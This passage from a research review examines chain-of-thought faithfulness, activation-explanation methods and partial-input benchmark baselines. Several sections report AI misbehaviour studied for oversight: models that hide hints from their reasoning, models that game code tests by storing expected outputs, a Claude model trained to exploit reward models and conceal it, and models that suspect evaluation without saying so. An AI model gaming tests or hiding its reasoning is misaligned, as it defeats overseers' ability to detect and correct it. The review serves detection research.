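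Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. They concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But more capable models also get more questions right without reasoning, which leaves fewer wrong answers for reasoning to correct. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. For example, a model might solve a sum internally and then write out the same steps.

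Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of openly available models. They found that some small models rarely changed their answers because they tended to choose the same letter whatever the question. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options and measured how often each model chose the same letter as before, without reasoning either time:

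corrected score = share of answers that are the same with and without reasoning / share of letters that are the same after shuffling

A high score is supposed to indicate unfaithful reasoning. The correction greatly lowered the scores of the less capable models. The corrected scores also tracked accuracy closely. A straight-line relationship between the two explained 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues therefore warned against measuring faithfulness by whether the answer changes.

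The formula probably produces part of this correlation. Two models that never change their answers after reasoning can still get different scores. If one always chooses "A", it repeats its letter after every shuffle and scores 1 / 1 = 1. If the other is always right and there are four options, shuffling leaves the right answer at the same letter a quarter of the time, so this model scores 1 / 0.25 = 4 and looks four times as unfaithful. The problem with easy questions doesn't depend on this formula, however. A fairer test would compare models on questions they answer equally well without reasoning.

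### Planted mistakes on harder questions

To study the effect of difficulty, Jia and Mu took questions that a model had already answered correctly, planted a mistake in one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows each model's original accuracy and the percentage of the time it followed the planted mistake to a wrong answer.

| Test | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
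|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5 / 3.9 | 55.3 / 12.4 | 38.5 / 5.1 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 74.8 / 22.3 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9 / 40.9 | 40.1 / 65.5 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama followed more mistakes on tests they found harder. The tests also contained different kinds of mistake, since the researchers changed numbers in the maths problems and inserted false statements elsewhere. But even among tests with changed numbers, Gemma followed 3.9% of the mistakes on school maths and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. Across MMLU subjects, which all used the same format and kinds of mistake, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

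The DeepSeek model, the only one trained specifically for reasoning, breaks the pattern. It was less accurate than Gemma on every test but followed fewer mistakes on two of the three, probably because its training taught it to check its work. So training matters as well as difficulty. The paper's figure of 98.8% for the influence of difficulty is a share of only the variation that its statistical model explained.

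The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a random sample of Gemma's BIG-Bench Hard responses, human reviewers found that 24% followed the mistake, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The automatic scoring had marked some correct answers wrong. The reviewers' rate was still higher than the 15% they found for MMLU and the 0% for school maths.

A model that follows a mistake planted in its reasoning must have used the text, but a model that recovers from the mistake hasn't necessarily ignored its original reasoning, because the question is still in the prompt and the model can redo the step. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recoveries from explicit corrections, but the share of recoveries counted as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on their instructions to the AI judge.

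The results suggest that a flaw in a model's reasoning may be a false alarm on easy questions, where the model may reach its answer whatever the reasoning contains. A flaw is more likely to matter on hard questions, but an overseer has to catch it before the model acts on it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect without planting mistakes. They had the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, two self-checks began with "Alternatively, maybe" and looked equally important, but one made no difference and the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Responses to easier problems were less likely to contain any step with a large effect.

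Du and colleagues also found that thinking mode, in which a model writes long reasoning before its answer, increased the share of responses that were likely, from the first step onward, to end correctly. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the share rose from 24% to 61%. They concluded that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to respond. But the 50 continuations included further reasoning, so the model may instead have been able to reach the answer reliably by reasoning. Telling these explanations apart would require a baseline without reasoning.

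### Reasoning with thinking mode switched off

It is hard to find out what a model would answer without written reasoning. Researchers often switch off the model's thinking mode, which for the Qwen3 models means placing an empty reasoning block before the answer, but the model can still reason in the answer itself.

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models to solve maths problems with thinking mode off. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as common. Much of the improvement came from the model's existing thinking behaviour returning in its visible answers, which the paper calls thinking leakage.

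One of the paper's measures of this change is a log-ratio that compares a response's probability under the original model with thinking mode on and with it off. The trained model's responses scored higher than the original's no-thinking responses in 94% of pairs. This shows that the trained model's responses more closely resemble the original's thinking-mode responses, but not that the resemblance caused the higher accuracy.

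To test the cause, Zhu and colleagues identified a small part of the model's internal activations that differed between the two modes. Replacing this part with the original model's values while the trained model wrote its answers removed 75% of the gain in accuracy. Replacing a part of the same size chosen for its high overall variation removed 22%, and replacing a random part removed none.

Even before training, answers with thinking turned off averaged 2,700 tokens, which is long enough to include substantial written reasoning. Comparing the two modes therefore measures the benefit of more reasoning rather than the benefit of having any. Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the model's probability for each answer letter before it could write anything.

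But a model can still do some of its reasoning internally. Bentham and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be able to use information that would otherwise appear in their reasoning steps. Thinking leakage isn't evidence of internal reasoning, because the extra reasoning was visible. Lanham and colleagues' results with dots don't rule out internal reasoning either, since they only show that extra tokens didn't help one model from 2023. If an answer stays the same without written reasoning, the text wasn't needed, but the model may still have reasoned internally.

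### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To test whether reasoning reports the true causes of an answer, researchers need to know at least one of those causes. They can add a hint to a question, such as an answer the user favours, and find the cases where it changes the model's answer. They then check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of such cases. These rates depend partly on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

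Reasoning that a hint test classifies as unfaithful may still have been needed to reach the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces such reasoning with three dots and, if the answer changes, counts it as faithful by this second test. The two tests can disagree without either being wrong, because a model might need its written reasoning to turn a hint into an answer but never mention the hint.

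### Tracing information from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for a more general test that doesn't require a planted hint. In their view, information from the prompt should reach the answer through the reasoning instead of bypassing it. They define three properties, writing P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer:

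| Property | Meaning | Measure | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The reasoning is enough to determine the answer | Uncertainty (entropy) about A when a separate model reads C | Lower |
| Completeness | The prompt adds nothing about the answer that isn't in the reasoning | KL divergence of p(A given C) from p(A given P and C) | Lower |
| Necessity | The answer depends on the reasoning | KL divergence of p(A given P) from p(A given P and C) | Higher |

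The researchers measure completeness and necessity by blocking part of the model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. For completeness, they block attention from the answer to the prompt, and for necessity, from the answer to the reasoning. They then compare the normal run with each blocked run, which serves as the baseline, using KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the two runs' probabilities.

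Suppose there are two possible answers, and a hint leads the model to give one of them a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.30 when the answer can't draw on the prompt, and only to 0.85 when it can't draw on the reasoning. The divergences are 0.79 for completeness and 0.01 for necessity, so the reasoning fails both tests, which means that most of the hint's influence on the answer didn't pass through the reasoning.

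Blocking the answer from attending to the prompt may not remove all of the prompt's influence, because the reasoning tokens can still attend to it. Their internal states could pass on information about the hint that isn't in the written text.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. AI judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen scored higher on the sufficiency measure, as expected, but lower on the attention-based necessity measure. The attention-based completeness measure was also unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer.

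The researchers therefore relied mainly on gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each token's internal representation would affect the answer. They used the reasoning's share of the total effect to measure necessity and the prompt's share to measure completeness. Both measures ranked the two models as expected. However, both measures add up the effects over all tokens without adjusting for length, so longer reasoning can get a larger share just by having more tokens.

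They also used these ideas in training. Their methods leave the reward unchanged but alter how the model learns from it. The most consistent one, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters. The researchers compared it with ordinary training on three tasks:

- **Arithmetic with hints:** The hints were right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught a small model to follow them, usually without mentioning them. CoT Gradient made mentions more common and improved accuracy when the hint was wrong. The measure counts any reasoning that contains the hinted number, though, and a correct calculation also contains it when the hint is right.
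- **Code repair:** Models learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a table instead of fixing the code. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of hidden ones. CoT Gradient didn't stop this, but it made the trick much more likely to appear in the reasoning.
- **Maths without hints in training:** When the researchers later added wrong hints, models trained with either method followed them about equally often. With CoT Gradient, the hinted value appeared in the reasoning in about 90% of those cases, while ordinary training made such mentions less common over time.

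The method therefore made shortcuts easier to see but didn't reliably prevent them. That still helps an overseer, who has to notice a shortcut before correcting it.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Other tests measure whether an explanation tells an observer anything new. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a second model, the simulator, to predict a model's answers. An explanation should make these predictions more accurate than the question alone does. But an explanation can also help by simply stating the answer, so the score controls for this:

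effect = accuracy with the question and explanation − accuracy with the question alone

score = (average effect for leaking explanations + average effect for the others) / 2

An explanation leaks if the simulator can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. Suppose 90% of explanations leak and raise accuracy by 2 points, while the other 10% lower it by 10. The overall effect is +0.8 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is −4. Equal weighting stops the leaking explanations from dominating, but it can make the score depend heavily on a few examples. In one of the paper's datasets, about 97% of the human explanations leaked, so the other 3% received half the weight.

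On that dataset, explanations from one model let the simulator predict 99.97% of that model's answers, but the adjusted score was 4.3 points, about the same as for human explanations. Hase and colleagues also found that explanations written to support a given answer scored higher than those written before the model had an answer. A high score shows that an explanation helps an observer predict the answer, but not that the model used the explanation.

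REV, a method from Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, asks what an explanation adds to a sentence that merely combines the question and answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the baseline sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is

log p(answer | explanation, baseline sentence) − log p(answer | baseline sentence)

REV takes its probabilities from two separately trained models, as pointwise V-information does. It gives a low score to an explanation that just repeats the baseline sentence, while leakage-adjusted simulatability rates such explanations highly. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human judges.

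The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Of two older models, GPT-3 had an average score of 0.92 with 77% accuracy, and LaMDA had an average score of 0.99 with 59% accuracy. Chen and colleagues concluded that the explanations supported the models' answers but didn't ensure that those answers were correct.

The choice of baseline causes another problem. *RORA* (2024) found that restating the question had a REV score of 0.436, higher than human explanations scored in two of Chen and colleagues' four datasets. REV gives its models the baseline sentence but not the original question, so the question can count as new information. RORA avoids this by including the question in the baseline.

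## Do explanations of a model's internal activations say more than its input text does?

A model's written reasoning may omit what led to its answer, so researchers also study the calculations inside the model. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use. People can't read these numbers directly, so some methods use a second language model, called the verbalizer, to describe an activation in words or answer questions about it.

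The activation is the evidence here, but the verbalizer can also draw on its own knowledge. If it can recover the input text from the activation, it may work out a plausible explanation from the text alone. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. A verbalizer might infer that conclusion itself and attribute it to the model.

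An activation depends only on the input text and the model's parameters, so any information it holds beyond the text must come from the parameters. A good test therefore keeps the text the same and changes the model.

### Answering without the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods of explaining activations. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into a model as it processes a short prompt. LIT (latent interpretation tuning) inserts the activations of all the input tokens into a model trained to answer questions about them. The test questions asked for facts about something in the input, such as the currency of the United States. In the baseline, the same kind of model received the input text and the question but no activations.

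| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

These averages over six kinds of fact show that a verbalizer could pass the test by treating the activations as a copy of the text. To check that this was possible, the researchers trained another model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstructed text and the question. It also averaged 64%. The averages don't show that the verbalizers ignored the activations, which were their only source of information about the input.

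### The same text in different models

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues then trained target models on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizers had never seen. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the details fitted the people's names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details among the people. The verbalizer had apparently based its answers on the names. In a third version, the details were invented too, and both methods scored zero. That version was especially hard because the verbalizer would have had to produce answers it had never seen.

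The researchers also tried the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The target's activations couldn't contain these facts, but LIT still averaged 27% correct, compared with 24% when both models had been taught them. Each detail had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, but teaching the target the facts made no visible difference.

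Activation oracles, verbalizers trained on a wider range of questions, have done better on some tests of this kind. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes their training, which includes predicting the text before or after an activation. In one of Anthropic's tests, the target model had been fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle could often name the word, although it had been trained only on activations from the original model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a stricter comparison using another type of verbalizer. Three versions of a model, each trained to hide a different word, read identical text, and the verbalizer gave three different answers, a difference the text can't explain.

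Oracles are less reliable when the difference is subtler. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in a model's responses both to complete problems and to versions with a necessary fact missing. The oracle received only the fragment's activations and had to classify whether a fact was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. In another test, on topics that Chinese models censor, an ordinary Qwen model that read only the transcript did about as well as the oracle. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations, probably because its training had weakened the model's censorship.

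However, the oracle did detect the change when the researchers pushed the target's activations slightly towards a pirate theme. The target's text barely changed, and a model given only the text detected nothing.

### Do models explain themselves best?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared how well different models explain Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to describe Llama's features, which are directions in the space of possible activations that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. The explainer received only the direction, with no accompanying text to paraphrase.

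The first score in the table measures how closely the descriptions matched reference descriptions of features left out of training. The second measures how well descriptions of complete activations predicted which other tokens had similar activations. Both are scaled to 100.

| Explainer | Features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
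| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama did, and the researchers found similar patterns when explainers predicted the effects of changing an activation or deleting part of the input. They call this advantage privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, did as well as the target, so an explainer doesn't have to be the target itself to have the advantage. Much of the advantage may come from familiarity with the format of the activations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only 12.6 on complete activations until the researchers trained a layer to translate the target's activations into its own format.

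Building the oracle from a copy of the target model can also be a disadvantage. *When activation oracles learn not to read* found that an oracle built from a model trained to hide a word rarely recovered that word.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a way to train verbalizers without labelled explanations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs. The verbalizer earns more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The score for the whole system is

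variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared error of guessing the mean activation)

The baseline is the best single guess without an explanation. A score of 0 means the explanations did not improve on that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Early versions sometimes produced garbled text, so both models learn from guesses made by Claude before the main training begins. Claude reads snippets of text and, without seeing any activations, guesses what a language model would be thinking at the end of each one.

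The finished explanations contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's theme were correct 64% of the time, but claims about specific details were correct only 24% of the time. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. On average, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens. They acknowledge that a model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of how informative the explanations are. They used those tests only to compare autoencoders with each other.

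In a more practical test, an AI agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models and conceal this. With the autoencoder, the agent could identify the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. The verbalizer was made from the same altered model, so it may have drawn on its own copy of the hidden knowledge. This matters for claims about what the altered model's activations represented at a particular moment, though not for an auditor who only wants to know what the model learned.

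One such claim is that a model suspects it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it in its output. But a verbalizer could recognise a test from the recovered text, so this result needs a comparison with a model that reads only the transcript. Steering gives stronger evidence. The explanations mentioned tests more often when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to Claude's activations, and less often when they subtracted it.

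*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations of activations with a transcript-only baseline. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours and measured how edits to the prompt affected them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then read transcripts and predicted whether edits would change the behaviour. Neither activation oracles nor natural language autoencoders improved its predictions for either target model. The autoencoder's explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

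### Accurate reconstruction from false statements

Researchers also tested how much Claude's initial guesses matter by asking it for false ones. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* as evidence that explanations that differ in plausibility can reconstruct activations about equally well.

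| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's guesses | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reconstruction training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false guesses therefore reconstructed activations almost as well, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One reason is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything else up. An autoencoder trained to describe only the end of the text reached 0.67, so the rest of the explanation added little. The false claims may also have contained hints about the text's theme.

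Guessing the mean activation is too weak a baseline to reveal this problem. An explanation that beats it contains useful information, but its statements may still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same distinction between identifying an activation and describing it correctly.

Lek and colleagues use a stronger baseline, an explanation of a closely related text with a different answer. A separate model answers a question from each explanation, and the score is

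log p(correct answer | matching explanation) − log p(correct answer | mismatched explanation)

If the text says that Alice lent Bob a book, an explanation that says only that a book was lent scores zero on the question of who lent it. During training, this score rose from about 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4, but the share of unsupported claims also increased. In all four autoencoders that Anthropic released, over 75% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This baseline wouldn't reliably detect false explanations either, because a false explanation can still help a reader choose the right answer.

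Another control changes one claim at a time and checks whether the reconstruction changes. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims in one released autoencoder's explanations. This is a lower bound, since the test misses some claims that matter. False claims can also affect the reconstruction. In artificial data where every fact was known, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording gave the reconstructor information about the activation. Using a separately trained reconstructor exposed these codes. For the facts expressed in code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

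A separate reconstructor trained on accurate descriptions would probably have been the best control for the autoencoder that started from false guesses. Checking the autoencoder's claims against the text also exposes the false guesses, but it can't verify claims about the model's thoughts.

Even a true explanation needs to be compared with a text-only baseline. Claude's ordinary guesses from the text alone already explained 0.61 of the variance, compared with 0.70 after full training. Some of the 0.09 increase may have come from training the reconstructor for longer.

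### Subtracting the original model

To find out what fine-tuning added to a model, researchers can use the original model as the baseline. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and describes the difference in words. It tests this method on models with different hidden words. The descriptions need a baseline too, because in one family of models, 40% of the descriptions of models with other hidden words mentioned "book". A mention of "book" is therefore weak evidence that it is the hidden word.

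Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, subtract output scores instead, so they don't need access to activations. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, chooses each token using

score = (1 + α) log p(token | fine-tuned model) − α log p(token | original model)

This is the context-aware decoding formula, with fine-tuning in place of the document. They set α to 1 and apply the plausibility constraint with its usual cutoff of one tenth. To avoid suggesting a topic, they leave out the usual chat formatting and start from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In". They generate 50 texts, and another model summarises what these reveal about the fine-tuning.

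The main test used 20 models, made by fine-tuning four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on each of five sets of false facts, about subjects such as cake baking and drug approval. A score of 4 out of 5 required recovering at least two specific facts, such as names or numbers. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. The Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method, averaged 2.42 and usually recovered only the general subject.

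The researchers also tried sampling from the fine-tuned model without subtraction. These are the average scores for two of the models:

| Setting | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction, with constraint | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| No subtraction, no constraint | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Subtraction, with constraint | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| Subtraction, no constraint | 3.60 | 3.96 |

Subtraction helped in every comparison, but the rise from 1.82 to 3.49 overstates its effect on Qwen. The constraint had removed many of the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and without the constraint the gain was 0.83 points. Even without subtraction, ordinary sampling from a vague opening revealed a lot.

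The method also recovered things that nobody had meant to teach the models. The model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly used the name of a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, and she appeared in the output for all five subjects. But the output can greatly exaggerate how common something was in training. For cake baking, she appeared in 49% of the generated texts and only 0.5% of the training documents.

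The method requires the original model and full next-token probabilities from both the original and fine-tuned models, which many commercial services don't provide. It worked on models fine-tuned on planted facts and on four existing reasoning datasets, but all of these models had narrow training. More varied fine-tuning could change many probabilities at once, which would make the results harder to interpret.

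## How much of a benchmark score can be earned without the evidence?

An explanation of an activation can look accurate just because the input text gave enough clues, and a benchmark score can mislead in the same way. If a model can answer questions about images without seeing them, a high score shows little about how well it interprets images. Partial-input tests measure how well a model can do without the evidence by withholding it and scoring the model as usual. Like the log-ratio, they compare results with and without the evidence, but they use accuracy over a whole test instead of the probability of one answer.

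Models can earn a large part of many benchmark scores without the evidence, though some common ways of reporting this exaggerate how much. Scoring well without the evidence also doesn't mean that models ignore it when they have it.

### Hypothesis-only and question-only tests

In natural language inference, the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal whether the premise implies it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports results for a simple classifier trained only on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MNLI, the classifier scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

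The clues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. SNLI's instructions gave workers an example premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as a hypothesis it implies. Words such as "animal" and "outdoors" became typical of implied hypotheses throughout the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues found these words by calculating the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral.

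Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On one dataset, with hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a model that also saw the premise was 80.6%. They noted that a hypothesis-only model may be using world knowledge, which is arguably part of understanding language, or only accidents of how people built the dataset.

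Researchers had already found this problem in questions about images. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) gives the example "What color is the sky?", which a model can learn to always answer with "blue". *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) tried to prevent this by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers. All the models did significantly worse on the new version, which suggests they had been relying on the questions.

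Having language models write the examples doesn't remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers that saw only the hypothesis also did well on model-written data. Classifiers trained on one model's examples did better on other models' examples than on human ones, so examples from different models may contain similar clues.

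### Image benchmarks without the images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, first normally and then with the same prompts but no images. The mirage score is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them. It averaged 70–80% for the models and ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks.

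The paper reports that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy that images added, which is equivalent to a mirage score above 50%. Its counts for a later experiment don't quite match this. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points.

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) checked 18 benchmarks by having five smaller models answer every question eight times from the text alone. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects. Some questions were worded so that only one answer was plausible, and others could be answered with a fact the models had learned in training.

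The result also depends on how researchers withhold the images. Models often behave as if they can see an image that isn't there. When asked for the number on a licence plate with no photograph attached, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, "BYR 3342". When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in a benchmark only when it assumes there is an image, but the instruction may instead have made GPT-5.1 more cautious. Either way, benchmark designers who screen questions by asking models to guess may miss many that models can answer from the text.

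Asadi and colleagues also trained a "super-guesser" for ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They fine-tuned a text-only, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 of the training questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The super-guesser had learned the benchmark's patterns from its training questions, so this isn't a fair comparison of radiology skill. Like the hypothesis-only classifiers, it shows how predictable the answers are, but not how other models reach theirs.

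### Correcting for guessing

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. The mirage score counts these lucky answers as if they came from the text. If c is the accuracy from random guessing, the corrected ratio is

(accuracy without evidence − c) / (accuracy with evidence − c)

Suppose a model scores 50% without images and 80% with them on a four-option test. The plain ratio is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.63, and the corrected one is 0.25 / 0.55 = 0.45. The results for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with four options per question, are close to this example:

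| Model | Without images | With images | Plain ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Correcting for guessing matters most for yes/no questions, where guessing earns 50%. A model that answered every question correctly with the images and could only guess without them would still have a mirage score of 50%. One of the three medical benchmarks in *Mirage* consists entirely of yes/no questions, which may partly explain why the medical benchmarks seemed easiest to answer without images.

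The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that uses the text to rule out two of four options will guess right half the time without knowing the answer. A model that refuses to answer without an image can score below the guessing rate, which makes the corrected ratio negative.

### Answer options without the question

A stricter test removes the question and leaves only the answer options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave such prompts to four language models on three datasets. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 points. Memorised test items alone didn't explain the results, and neither did the models' preferences for particular options. The models could sometimes infer the question from the options.

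*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a model can choose the right answer from the options alone. Given the options "soda can", "styrofoam plates", "motor oil" and "medicine", a model might choose the can because soda is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling. In the second case, it has more or less answered the intended question. The researchers had three models answer from the options and then guess the question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right answer but the guessed question didn't match the real one.

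On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. Shortcuts were more common in HellaSwag, at 31%. Removing the items with shortcuts from all 12 benchmarks in the study did not change the ranking of ten models.

The 6% may understate the problem, because a model that had memorised an item could also reconstruct its question. The same study found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online. It reports this as a separate flaw, but the shortcut measure can't distinguish a question the model remembered from one it inferred.

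More reasoning doesn't seem to help much when the question is missing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that when GPT-5 Mini saw only the answer options, raising its reasoning effort lengthened its reasoning but improved its accuracy only slightly.

### Whether models use evidence they could do without

If a model scores 50% without images and 80% with them, the images may account for more than 30 points of its score. The 30-point gain is a net change and, as with the subtraction methods for images and sound, it can hide answers that went from right to wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies models that look for the mistake in another AI system's work, therefore reports losses as well as gains.

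The model may also have used the images on questions it could have answered without them. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) rejected simply subtracting the score without the evidence for this reason. It instead ranked models on a test set designed to penalise them for ignoring the question. The rankings didn't change enough to suggest that any model's rank came mainly from clues in the answer options.

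Changing the evidence is a more direct test than removing it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly and edited the premises so that a different label became correct. Models trained on full examples could still use the new premises, despite strong clues in the hypotheses. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on such clues, depending on the task and the dataset.

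*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects in photographs, with some or all of the image removed. Dropping a random 75% of the image tokens lowered the accuracy of two models by only about 3%. Without any image, seven models scored between 50% and 57%, close to guessing. So the models needed the image, but not much of its detail.

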